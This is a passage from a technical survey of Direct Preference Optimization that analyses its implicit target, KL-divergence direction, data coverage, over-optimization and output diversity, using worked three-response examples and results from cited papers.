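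If a reward model is available, training can avoid the logistic loss. Kim and colleagues discuss methods that minimize the squared difference between the gap in implicit rewards and the gap in known rewards. When the current policy generates the pairs and the implicit rewards still use the original pi_ref, the gradient of this squared loss is an exact multiple of the gradient of J, provided that training doesn't differentiate through the sampling. The three-response policy would then settle at the reverse-KL value of -0.995, which it did not do when only the pair source changed.

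### Changing the reference each round

On-policy DPO needs the original reference to keep its target fixed. A developer might instead use the latest policy as the new reference after each round. Kim and colleagues warn against this, because every round then applies the reward again:

```
after K rounds:  policy(y)  proportional to  pi_ref(y) * exp( K * r(y) / beta )
```

If each round reaches its optimum, five rounds at beta = 0.1 give the tilted optimum for beta = 0.02. For two responses that start out equally likely and have a reward gap of 0.5, the odds favoring the higher-reward response rise from 148 to 1 after one round to about 72 billion to 1 after five, even though each round matches its target perfectly.

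*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a single step of this kind, in which the penalty keeps the new policy close to the one that collected the data. The step minimizes the reverse KL to a tilted version of that earlier policy. Repeating it with the raw reward moves the target each time. Kim and colleagues propose subtracting the implicit reward already learned, so that each round adds only the reward still missing. With full subtraction and exact fits, the target stays at the original pi*.

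### Pairs from other models

Developers often train on existing datasets whose responses came from other models. The covariance formula still applies if each pair consists of two independent draws from one distribution mu, but mu is neither the reference nor the policy, so the DPO step need not resemble either KL step, even at the start of training.

Suppose the pairs in the three-response example come from another model, which writes response 2 only 5% of the time and responses 1 and 3 equally often otherwise. DPO settles at t = 0.38 and lowers the probability of response 2, the best one, from 33% to 22%. This drop occurs whenever the other model writes response 2 less than about 12% of the time, even though people judge response 2 correctly whenever it appears.

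Drawing the pairs from a better model doesn't necessarily bring DPO to a KL minimizer. Drawing them from pi* itself gives t = -0.55, short of the forward-KL value of -0.68. About two-thirds of the useful pairs then compare responses 1 and 2, and training on that comparison alone would give t = -0.5. Training DPO on pairs from the target therefore differs from averaging over the target, as the forward KL does. Rejection sampling can bring a dataset closer to pi*, and Shi and colleagues interpret one earlier method this way. It may improve the data without making the DPO loss a forward KL over responses.

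Datasets can also pair a response from one model with a response from another. If these are independent draws from mu and nu, the average product in the DPO step becomes

```
Cov_mu( e, g )  +  Cov_nu( e, g )
    + ( mean of e under mu - mean of e under nu )
    * ( mean of g under mu - mean of g under nu )
```

The last term rewards whatever distinguishes the two models' outputs. In one extreme case, one model always writes response 2 and the other always writes response 3. The covariances are then zero, so the last term provides the whole update and DPO goes to t = -2. If one model always writes response 1 and the other always writes response 3, DPO goes to t = 1.

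Using another model also changes how much data DPO needs. Kim and colleagues note that their lower bound for a fixed dataset then depends on how well that model's responses, rather than the original policy's, represent pi*. A strong external model could therefore provide more informative pairs than the reference, and a weak or narrow one less informative pairs. Tajwar and colleagues' experiments with fresh samples favor on-policy data when the best responses are rare in the existing dataset.

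### Reducing the dependence on the source

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which changes the loss instead of the pairs. It adds an adjustable number, delta(y), to the implicit reward of each response during training. These numbers can account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent. AuxDPO requires delta to have zero covariance with g under the reference, so that delta does not also account for the part that the policy can represent.

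In the three-response example, this condition makes delta equal for responses 1 and 2. The true rewards then separate into two parts:

```
(1, 2, 0)  =  (-0.5, 0.5, 0)  +  (1.5, 1.5, 0)
              policy's part       delta
```

With enough comparisons to link all three responses, AuxDPO gives beta * t = -0.5 no matter which pair is most common, so the reversal doesn't occur. At a large beta, it also agrees with the policy that maximizes J, as it is designed to. At beta = 1, it gives t = -0.5, which is still far from the reverse-KL minimizer.

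In practice, Gopalan and colleagues approximate the condition by averaging over the responses in the dataset. If those came from other models, the average is no longer over the reference, and some dependence on the pair source may return. AuxDPO still helped in their experiments with UltraFeedback, whose responses came from various models. After training on it, Llama-3.1-8B scored 39.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, with AuxDPO and 27.1% with DPO, compared with 25.4% before training. These accuracies don't show whether the trained policy was closer to pi* in either direction of KL.

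## How coverage changes the answer

Coverage is the extent to which the compared responses include those a policy might produce. The DPO loss does not depend on the probability the policy gives to a response that never appears in the pairs. When coverage is poor, policies very far from the tilted optimum pi* can therefore have the same loss as pi*, and something other than the loss must determine which one training produces.

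### A response that nobody compares

Suppose the reference gives three responses probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, their rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and beta is 1. People compare only responses 1 and 2, an unlimited number of times. These two are equally likely under the reference, so the loss is lowest whenever the policy makes response 1 e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as response 2.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | DPO loss | KL(pi* \|\| policy) | KL(policy \|\| pi*) |
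|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted optimum | 0.723 | 0.266 | 0.011 | 0.582 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.693 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Policy that favors response 3 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.990 | 0.582 | 4.50 | 4.42 |
| DPO from the reference, independent scores | 0.718 | 0.264 | 0.018 | 0.582 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The policy that produces response 3 in 99% of samples has the lowest possible DPO loss. It is about 4.5 nats from pi* in both directions of KL divergence, much farther than the untrained reference is. The regularized objective J is 0.49 for the reference and -3.81 for this policy.

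If every response had its own score, gradient descent would not find it, because each DPO step would change only the scores of responses 1 and 2, and response 3 would stay near its original probability. The last row of the table is almost identical to pi* because of the starting point. If something else in training raised the score of response 3, the loss would not push it back down.

A larger beta would keep the odds between responses 1 and 2 closer to their original value but would still leave response 3 unconstrained. In the derivation of DPO, beta multiplies a penalty averaged over everything the policy produces, but in the loss it multiplies only the log-ratios of the compared responses.

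### Coverage by the reference and by the dataset

The reference model does cover response 3, which it produces 2% of the time. But if the dataset has only one pair for the prompt, drawn from the reference model, it misses response 3 about 96% of the time. Even with 50 pairs, it misses response 3 13% of the time.

Conversely, a dataset of answers from stronger models may be full of responses that the reference hardly ever writes. The reference's probabilities help determine pi* because the tilt multiplies them, so a good response that starts at one in a billion may still be rare after the tilt. The dataset determines which parts of pi* the loss can enforce. A policy can therefore miss a mode of pi* because nobody compared the responses there, regardless of the direction of any KL divergence.

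### Global and local coverage

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues theoretically compare DPO with online RLHF, which samples from the policy during training. They assume that the preference pairs come from the reference policy and use two coverage conditions. Global coverage requires policy(y)/pi_ref(y) to stay below some constant for every policy. Local coverage requires this only for policies whose KL(policy || pi_ref) is below a set limit.

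Both methods learn rewards from the pairs, DPO through its implicit reward and RLHF through a separate model. Let error be the average squared mistake in these rewards on responses from the reference. The guarantees are then, up to constant factors:

```
DPO:          J(pi*) - J(policy)  <=  C_global * sqrt(error)
online RLHF:  J(pi*) - J(policy)  <=  C_local  * sqrt(error)
```

The constants relate accuracy on the reference's responses to accuracy on another policy's responses. C_local is never larger than C_global and can be much smaller.

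RLHF needs only local coverage because it computes its KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy. If the reward model's outputs lie between -R and R, the policy that RLHF selects has a J, computed with these outputs, at least as high as the reference's. Moving away from the reference can gain at most 2R in reward, so KL(policy || pi_ref) is at most 2R/beta.

To show that DPO has no such protection, Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, the third of which the reference policy never produces. They suppose that DPO underestimates the rewards of the first two by the same small amount. If that amount is 0.01 and beta is 0.1, the probability of each falls by a factor of e^-0.1, and the third response gets the remaining 9.5%. The gap between the first two implicit rewards is still correct, so the DPO loss is at its minimum. But KL(policy || pi_ref) is infinite, so J is minus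 infinity. They prove a similar result for IPO.

The infinity depends on the reference's probability being exactly zero. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* defines the DPO loss as infinite for any policy that produces a response the reference never produces, which would rule out the counterexample. In any case, a language model's softmax gives every response a nonzero probability. In the example with 0.02 in place of zero, the problem remains but the damage is finite.

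RLHF's advantage also depends on the reward model being bounded. Song and colleagues concede that RLHF would fail in the same way if the reward model gave the uncovered response an unlimited reward. They consider the bound realistic because developers usually clip or normalize rewards, while nothing comparable limits DPO's implicit rewards.

How much this bound helps depends on beta. In the example with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, suppose the reward model's outputs lie between -1 and 1 and it has learned the correct gap of 1 between responses 1 and 2. At worst, it rates response 3 one point above response 1. RLHF then produces response 3 about 7.5% of the time at beta = 1, but 99.9% of the time at beta = 0.1. Sampling from the policy applies the KL penalty to every response, but it adds no preference data about response 3. Song and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that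 a bounded KL can still allow exponentially large ratios between the policy and the reference.

### Adding the penalty back

The hybrid method HyPO keeps the DPO loss on the existing pairs and adds lambda * KL(policy || pi_ref), estimated from responses that the current policy generates during training. It requires neither labels for these responses nor a reward model.

In the three-response example, a very small lambda would rule out the policy that gives response 3 a probability of 99%. The policy closest to the reference by this KL, among all those that minimize the DPO loss, gives response 3 about 2.2%. That is twice its probability under pi*, but the reverse KL to pi* is only about 0.005. A larger lambda would also pull responses 1 and 2 towards their original odds, so HyPO would no longer have exactly the same target as DPO.

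On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, GPT-4 judged the trained models' summaries. Song and colleagues report these averages over three seeds:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL(policy \|\| pi_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO stayed closer to the reference than DPO did and produced better summaries. It also drifted less when training continued for five epochs. Its win rate was lower than that of PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better. These results support the claim that DPO's built-in penalty is too weak away from the data. They don't show whether HyPO recovers more of the good responses that the pairs leave out.

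### Probability on unseen responses

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They prove that every policy PPO can reach by exactly optimizing a fitted reward model also minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach every policy that minimizes the DPO loss. In their counterexample, the reference policy gives two responses 50% each and never produces a third. The only preference label ranks the first response above the second. DPO can then produce a policy that gives the first response 10% and the third 90%, because giving the second response zero probability is enough to minimize the loss.

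The one-sided label drives the probability of the second response to zero, and the missing comparison leaves the probability of the third unconstrained. Song and colleagues' version requires only the missing comparison, because it keeps the rewards bounded and the preference for the first response less than certain.

In a small experiment with eight prompts and eight possible responses, Xu and colleagues trained neural networks on a few pairs per prompt. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the pairs from 0.11 to 0.23, although it was not the best response to its prompt. The fitted reward model also gave some unseen responses rewards that were too high, but PPO's penalty kept their probabilities low.

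They then trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels safety and helpfulness separately. The dataset's responses differed from the text they had used to train the initial model. The helpfulness scores below are relative to a published model called Beaver.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO from the initial model | 55.4% | -4.19 |
| DPO after supervised training on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | -1.62 |
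| Fourth round of DPO on newly generated pairs | 99.9% | -2.96 |
| PPO from the initial model | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the gains in safety to a smaller mismatch between the model and the pairs. That is plausible, but both changes also alter the target. Supervised training produces a new reference, and the iterative runs replaced the reference with the latest policy after every round, so each round applied the reward again. Wider coverage was not always better. When they removed pairs with two unsafe responses, safety rose from 71.8% to 80.8% and helpfulness from -1.62 to 2.46.

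The worst failure was on CodeContest, a set of programming problems, where Xu and colleagues paired correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. The supervised model solved 15.2% of the test problems when it could submit ten of 1,000 attempts. After DPO it solved none and often wrote meaningless code, while PPO raised the rate to 22.4%. A shift of probability to programs outside the dataset would explain this, but the researchers did not measure where the probability went. Iterative DPO, which generates new pairs, solved only 3.2%.

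### Over-optimization without a reward model

In RLHF, over-optimization means that the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality of the responses stalls or falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in methods that have no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using DPO, IPO and a hinge-loss method, at seven values of beta.

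As the policies moved further from the reference, their win rates first rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs were at their best within the first quarter of an epoch. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, and IPO was less prone to the problem than DPO. The trend followed a formula from earlier work on RLHF, in which d is the square root of KL(policy || pi_ref) and a and b are fitted constants:

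```
quality  =  d * ( a - b * log d )
```

They attribute the decline to the many policies that the loss doesn't rule out, as in the three-response example. Noisy labels and interference between prompts could also contribute, and the curve alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

The best value of beta can be close to one that ruins the model. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback. As they lowered beta from 0.1, scores on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark improved at first. The Tulu 2 model's score peaked at 10.5 with beta = 0.02 and fell to 7.9 at 0.01, and at 0.005 the model produced degenerate text. Lowering beta also caused extreme changes in probability for more tokens.

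Liu and colleagues also tried stronger models as the reference. This helped only when the stronger model was similar to the one being trained, for example in architecture or in the text it had learned from. Coverage may partly explain this. The DPO loss uses the reference's probabilities only for the compared responses, so the trained model can match a different reference on other responses only through what the two models already have in common.

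### Guarantees and their assumptions

Several methods try to make DPO safe under partial coverage by being pessimistic, which means assuming that a response is bad when the data give little information about it. Their guarantees use a number called the concentrability coefficient. If the pairs come from the reference, it is

```
C(policy) = average over policy of [ policy(y) / pi_ref(y) ]
```

In the three-response example, C is 1.2 for pi* and 49 for the policy that favors response 3. If a method has a single-policy guarantee, the data it needs grows with the C of the policy it has to match, here 1.2. With an all-policy guarantee, the data it needs grows with the largest C in the class. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* cites proofs that DPO's data requirement grows with the largest C, so DPO can do worse than a well-covered policy because other policies in the class are badly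 covered.

The paper's remedy, chi-squared preference optimization, changes one term of the DPO loss:

```
DPO:           beta * log(ratio)
chi-squared:   beta * [ ratio + log(ratio) ],    ratio = policy(y) / pi_ref(y)
```

This corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty to the usual KL penalty. The new target can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/beta, where R is the range of the rewards. DPO's limit is exp(R/beta). With R = 1 and beta = 0.1, these factors are roughly 11 and 22,000.

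Even with the chi-squared term, the loss can reach its minimum at a policy that puts 99% of its probability on response 3 when people compare only responses 1 and 2. The proof excludes such policies by also assuming a limit on the gap between the implicit rewards of any two responses, including those that nobody compared. The chi-squared term makes this limit more effective. For this policy, the largest gap is about 59 with the term and about 9 without it, although the true rewards differ by at most 1.

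The theorem also assumes that the pairs come from the reference policy, that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and that the policy class contains the new target. Its error bound contains a factor of exp(2R), and to get the best rate, the developer must tune beta to a coverage coefficient that is normally unknown. DPO with an added supervised term has a similar guarantee if the policy class is convex, meaning that a mixture of two policies in the class is also in the class. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proves that this guarantee fails without convexity, which language models lack. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends the chi-squared method to a differentially private and robust version.

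Many datasets violate the requirement that the pairs come from the reference. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement with a method called PEPO, which splits the pairs into separate subsets and trains a model on each with a slightly more cautious DPO loss. To generate text, PEPO adjusts the models' probabilities to a common scale, takes the lowest one for each response, and renormalizes, so a response is likely only if all the models favor it.

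This gives a single-policy guarantee without requiring knowledge of where the responses came from, but only for tabular policies. The required number of pairs grows with the square of the number of possible responses. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token responses, so the bound has no direct use for a language model. Barla and colleagues say that finding a guarantee that covers both general policy classes and unknown data sources is an open problem.

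In experiments on UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped, while PEPO's leveled off. At its best epoch, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with Llama-3-8B, against 70.7% for the chi-squared method and 69.7% for DPO with a supervised term. These runs combined only two or three models and applied the minimum token by token, so they test the general idea more than the theorem. Disagreement between models is also informative only if they make different mistakes, and models that start from the same reference may all overrate the same unseen response.

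None of these guarantees makes DPO mass-covering. Pessimism steers the policy away from responses that the data cover poorly, so the policy may leave out good responses among them. This resembles reverse KL, except that the dataset determines which responses are left out.

### Near and far reward peaks

Tajwar and colleagues varied the two kinds of coverage in experiments. They first used an artificial task with a known reward and ten-token responses. In one version, the reference model rarely produced the best responses. In the other, the best responses were roughly the ones it produced most often.

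On fixed data, IPO reached a higher reward than methods that only raise the probability of good responses. Its lead was smaller when the reference policy already favored the best responses, and in a simpler version of the experiment with one-token responses, supervised training on the best of several samples beat it. In both versions, IPO learned faster and performed better when it trained on fresh samples from the current policy.

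They then gave language models three tasks with rewards based on length. Min Length rewarded shorter responses, while the reference usually wrote longer ones. Mode Length gave the highest reward at a length of 203, the average in the dataset. Skew Length again rewarded short responses, but they cut 95% of the responses in the dataset to lengths drawn from a distribution skewed toward short lengths. The dataset therefore covered the best responses much better than the reference did.

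| | Dataset resembles the reference | Dataset differs from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference already favors the best responses | Mode Length: DPO and supervised methods perform alike | Not tested |
| Best responses are rare under the reference | Min Length: DPO does much better | Skew Length: DPO does much better |

On-policy DPO, which used a reward model to judge responses, did best in Min Length and Skew Length. It converged faster than offline DPO and ended with shorter responses. Using on-policy samples made little difference in Mode Length. Tajwar and colleagues found the same pattern in PPO when they varied how recent its samples were, with the largest effect in Skew Length.

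The results also held on real prompts. DPO improved the score from a separate reward model much more than supervised training on the preferred responses did. This was true both on AlpacaFarm, where the response pairs came from the reference model, and on UltraFeedback, where they came from other models.

The benefit of the negative gradient shrinks when the reference model already favors good responses. Tajwar and colleagues connect this benefit to mode-seeking, but a simpler explanation is that the methods have different targets. Supervised training on the preferred responses can at most double a response's frequency, which may be enough when the best responses are already common but is far too little when they are very rare.

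These experiments also measure average reward, and each length task has a single best length. A policy that concentrates on one good answer and a policy that covers several would both score well, so the results don't test the mode-seeking claim.

The uncovered-response problem should be most visible in the table's untested cell, where the reference model already does well and the preference pairs concern something else. Training on those pairs would improve the model little, and DPO could move probability away from good responses without increasing its loss.

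### What shared parameters can supply

Training a language model on comparisons between some responses also changes the probabilities of others. Song and colleagues prove that this can make up for missing data when both the reward and the log-probability of a response depend linearly on a known list of features. In one case they construct, the best response never appears in the data, but DPO raises its probability without raising that of any response that does appear.

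Suppose three responses have values of 1, 2 and 3 on a single feature, and their rewards equal those values. The reference policy gives each response a probability of 1/3, beta is 1, and people compare only the first two. The trained policy is proportional to exp(t * feature), so matching the observed reward gap of 1 requires t = 1.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 (never compared) |
|---|---|---|---|
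| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Policy after DPO | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| pi* if response 3 has reward 3 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| pi* if response 3 has reward 0 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |

DPO reaches pi* exactly even though the preferred response has become less likely, so likelihood displacement is harmless here, and even necessary. If response 3 instead has a reward of 0, pi* favors response 2, but the pairs stay the same, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the data. The trained policy also stays the same, which puts it 0.73 nats from pi* by the forward KL and 1.00 by the reverse KL.

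The feature could be length. If people prefer a two-paragraph answer to a one-paragraph answer, a model may extrapolate that ten paragraphs would be better still. In their over-optimization experiments, Rafailov and colleagues measured how well length alone predicted DPO's implicit reward on new responses. It predicted the reward much better in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and better in every model when the KL budget was small. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features when it has limited capacity or must stay close to the reference. Such a policy may concentrate on long answers because length was the easiest pattern to learn from the pairs, whether or not pi* has a peak there.

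## What measurements on trained models show

In the small examples, we can compute the tilted optimum pi* and measure exactly how far a trained policy is from it. A language model has too many possible responses for that, so researchers usually measure the average reward, how often a judge prefers the model's answers, or how much those answers vary. None of these is a divergence from pi*, although reward is closely tied to the reverse KL.

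### Reward at a given distance from the reference

Ji and colleagues supported their forward-KL argument with experiments published in 2024. In the most controlled one, they used GPT-2 large to continue the openings of film reviews. The reward was the log-odds of a positive review according to a sentiment classifier, so the researchers knew the true reward of every completion. They tested checkpoints on 512 openings, with four completions each, and plotted the average reward against KL(policy || pi_ref). The better method is the one with the higher average reward at the same KL divergence from the reference.

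EXO did better than DPO when both were trained on pairs. In a second set of runs, both were trained on K completions per opening, which a reward model fitted to the preference data had scored. DPO's curve improved from pairs to K = 4 but worsened at K = 8, while EXO's began to settle as K grew. Ji and colleagues interpret DPO's decline at K = 8 as mean-seeking behavior.

This plot favors EXO from the start. Rearranging the two expressions for the regularized objective J gives

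```
average reward  =  beta * KL(policy || pi_ref)
                   -  beta * KL(policy || pi*)  +  beta * log Z
```

If two policies are equally far from the reference, the one with the higher reward is therefore closer to pi* by the reverse KL, for any beta. EXO minimizes this divergence in its large-K limit. The plot is good evidence that DPO's policies were further from pi* by the reverse KL, but neither axis measures the forward KL, so a policy that covered more of pi* could have scored worse.

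Two fits can also minimize opposite divergences and still lie on the same curve of average reward against distance from the reference. In the earlier example with three responses and rewards of 1, 2 and 0, the forward-KL fit has an average reward of 1.28 at a distance of 0.14, and the reverse-KL fit has an average reward of 1.42 at a distance of 0.26. Both lie on one curve because the policy has only one parameter.

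The effect of K is more relevant, since the forward-KL theorem is about large K. The improvement from pairs to K = 4 can't be attributed to K alone, because the second set of runs also replaced the true reward with a learned one and reduced beta from 0.1 to 0.01. The comparison between K = 4 and K = 8 is cleaner, and DPO's decline there is what one would expect if it were approaching a forward-KL fit that earns less reward. The decline could also come from the reward model's mistakes, which choosing the best of eight completions exploits more than choosing the best of four. But EXO used the same scores without getting worse, so those mistakes can't be the whole explanation. The evidence is therefore one suggestive comparison on one task, at small values of K.

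### A comparison with the tilted optimum

Ji and colleagues also compared the trained policies with pi* itself, which is what the dispute requires. They took one opening, drew 256 completions from the reference and gave each completion three weights:

```
for the DPO and EXO policies:   policy(y) / pi_ref(y)
for pi*:                        exp( r(y) / beta )
```

Ji and colleagues scaled each set of weights to average 1, smoothed the results and plotted them against the completion's log-probability under the reference. EXO's curve stayed close to that of pi* for completions that were likely under the reference. DPO's curve was too high for the unlikely ones, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the forward KL. An appendix repeats the plot for ten randomly chosen openings, with similar results.

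This pattern may reflect how far each policy moved from the reference rather than which divergence it minimizes. The reference has a weight of 1 everywhere on this plot. If pi* falls below 1 among unlikely completions, a policy that has barely moved from the reference will be above pi* there, whichever divergence it minimizes. Ji and colleagues trained both methods with the same settings, but this doesn't make the two policies equally far from the reference. A fairer plot would compare checkpoints with equal KL(policy || pi_ref).

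The curve for pi* may also depend on very few completions. At beta = 0.1, a completion gets 148 times the weight of one whose reward is 0.5 lower, and log-odds of sentiment can easily differ by more than 0.5. The sample-size rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis implies that 256 draws are enough only if KL(pi* || pi_ref) is at most about 5.5 nats.

Because the weights are scaled, the plot would look the same if DPO had halved the probability of all 256 completions and moved the other half to text that the reference model rarely generates. The plot therefore can't show the kind of displacement that Razin and colleagues found. Length could also matter, because a completion's total log-probability falls as it gets longer. The "unlikely" completions may just be the long ones, in which case a policy that had learned to write longer completions would appear to overestimate the tail.

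### Win rates

The largest difference between the two losses appeared in tests on ordinary preference data. Ji and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B to summarize Reddit posts from TL;DR and to give helpful answers in the Anthropic-HH dialogues. GPT-4 then compared the model's outputs from before and after preference training.

| Task and training data | DPO win rate | EXO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, preference pairs | 57.0% | 83.0% |
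| TL;DR, four scored responses per prompt | 70.0% | 88.5% |
| Anthropic-HH, preference pairs | 58.0% | 73.0% |
| Anthropic-HH, four scored responses per prompt | 75.5% | 83.5% |

Each figure comes from 100 prompts, and GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders. The sampling error on DPO's 57% is up to about 10 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the 26-point gap.

The choice of settings is a more likely explanation. Both methods used the same coefficients, learning rate and single epoch of training, but the published tuning experiments varied the coefficients only for EXO. With beta fixed at 0.05 on Anthropic-HH, EXO's win rate ranged from 76.5% to 83.5%, depending on how the researchers divided beta between the reward and the policy. DPO might have done better with settings chosen for it.

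The table also fits the forward-KL explanation poorly. Training on four responses drawn from the reference brings DPO closer to the conditions of the theorem, so if the direction of the divergence were holding DPO back, one might expect its win rate to fall. It rose by 13 points on TL;DR and 17.5 on Anthropic-HH. This doesn't refute the explanation, because beta was also lowered tenfold and a reward model was introduced when the data changed.

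A win rate is weak evidence about coverage. GPT-4 judged one output per prompt from each model, so a policy that always wrote the same excellent summary of a post would beat one that wrote twenty different summaries of slightly lower quality.

### A second group's comparison

Han and colleagues took the EXO and DPO figures in their comparison table from Ji and colleagues, so the large lead it shows for EXO doesn't count as a replication. For EXO on TL;DR with scored responses, they print 84.5% where the original has 88.5%.

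Their own runs provide some independent evidence. They used a family of losses that approaches EXO's loss as a parameter, alpha, goes to 0 and DPO's as it goes to 1. On Anthropic-HH pairs with Pythia-2.8B, the win rate changed smoothly with alpha and was highest at 0.1, close to the EXO end, where the model beat its starting point 80.5% of the time. This supports the ranking that Ji and colleagues found, though the runs used the same model, dataset and judging prompt, and largely the same training settings.

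The ranking didn't hold for larger models. For two versions each of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, Han and colleagues report the best result over a range of alpha. The best alpha was 0.99 for three of the models and 0.925 for the fourth, all close to the DPO end. These models had length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores 0.6 to 2.2 points higher than models trained with SimPO, which uses a logistic loss like DPO's.

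Besides model size, the two experiments differed in their datasets and losses. The losses for the larger models used the average log-probability per token in place of DPO's implicit reward. They contain no reference policy, so pi* as defined here isn't their target. Because of these differences, the results don't show that larger models favor DPO's direction, only that the advantage of EXO's direction on Pythia isn't a general rule.

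Han and colleagues describe alpha as a way to move between mode-seeking and mode-covering. They again measured only the quality of the outputs, so the description comes from the theory of the divergences.

### Variety at each stage of training

Testing whether a model covers several good answers requires sampling many answers to the same prompt. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did this for the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a model family with a released checkpoint from every training stage. Two Olmo 3 lines, Think and Instruct, went through supervised training, DPO and reinforcement learning in the same order but on different data. For each of 15 tasks, the researchers sampled 16 outputs per prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning, using the average distance between their sentence embeddings.

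| Variety left, as a share of the base model's | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 38% | 62% |
| After DPO | 34% | 39% |
| After reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% |

DPO's effect should be measured against the model after supervised training rather than the base model, because the supervised model is DPO's reference. In Think, DPO removed about 11% of the variety left after supervised training, and in Instruct it removed 37%. Variety rose slightly during DPO in Think on three mathematics and coding tasks, and in Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

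Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had already lost so much variety that little remained for DPO to remove. The similar levels after DPO, 34% and 39%, fit this explanation. But the two models also trained on different preference pairs. Instruct used about 260,000, including multi-turn conversations and comparisons judged by a GPT model, while Think used about 200,000. Because the reference model and the pairs both differed, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either.

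Whether variety falls also depends on how it is measured. Stories from the final Think model varied much more in wording than the base model's, with a lexical score of 0.80 against 0.23, but their variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When the researchers counted only correct outputs, 38% of the fall in variety during training remained on MBPP, a set of programming problems, and 83% remained on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. A policy that approaches pi* should lose its wrong answers, so only narrowing among correct answers could be evidence of a departure from pi*, and some of that narrowing may be present in pi* itself.

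Karouzos and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which sharpens each next-token distribution, and excluded the least likely tokens. These settings can make two policies with modestly different probabilities look very different in their samples, and rare answers that a policy still covers may never appear.

Their measures compare a model's outputs with one another and with earlier checkpoints' outputs, but not with pi*. For most of these tasks, nobody knows the reward behind the preference labels, so it isn't clear how varied pi*'s outputs would be. A 37% drop in variety could mean that DPO made the model less varied than pi*, or that pi* itself has little variety and DPO was moving the model towards it.

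Other studies also disagree about how much of the loss of variety is due to DPO. Karouzos and colleagues cite Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), who found that variety in models' stories dropped most steeply at the DPO stage. They also cite Shypula and colleagues, who found that preference-tuned models retain more variety when one counts only high-quality outputs.

### Changing the target on purpose

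One way to test the sharp-target explanation is to change the target and see whether the outputs change with it. Omura and colleagues did this with Mistral-7B by varying alpha, H-DPO's weight on entropy (unrelated to the alpha of Han and colleagues). Lowering alpha from DPO's value of 1 reduced the entropy of the outputs, as described earlier, and raising it to 1.2 increased the entropy from 1.32 to 1.72. Self-BLEU, a measure of overlap between outputs, was 0.39 at an alpha of 0.8, 0.33 at 1 and 0.25 at 1.2. The results at every intermediate setting followed the expected order.

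The outputs thus moved toward the target. Since the loss has the same logistic form throughout, this is evidence that the target accounts for part of the variety after DPO. This evidence doesn't show how closely any of the policies matched its target. The results table also has no row for the model before preference training, so it can't show whether ordinary DPO reduced variety.

Slocum and colleagues made a similar argument in 2025. According to *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026), they showed that preference learning with a KL penalty can amplify dominant preferences. The formula for pi* predicts this when beta is small. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that their remedy splits the penalty so that a developer can control variety and closeness to the reference separately.

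### A task where the target is known

For one experiment, we can work out what pi* looks like without knowing beta. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. They gave each output a reward of 1 if it followed the required format and 0 otherwise. For DPO, they paired valid outputs with invalid ones.

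All valid outputs have the same reward, so the optimal policy, pi*, removes nearly all the invalid outputs and keeps the valid ones in the same proportions as the starting model. Among valid outputs, it should therefore use each name as often as the starting model did. The starting model named more than 10% of its characters Astrid.

DPO reduced the variety of the attributes, and reduced it more when trained on fresh outputs from the current model (online) than on a fixed set (offline). The sharpness of the target, pi*, can't explain this, because pi* is no sharper than the reference model among valid outputs. Of the experiments considered here, this is the best evidence that DPO can concentrate probability more than pi* does.

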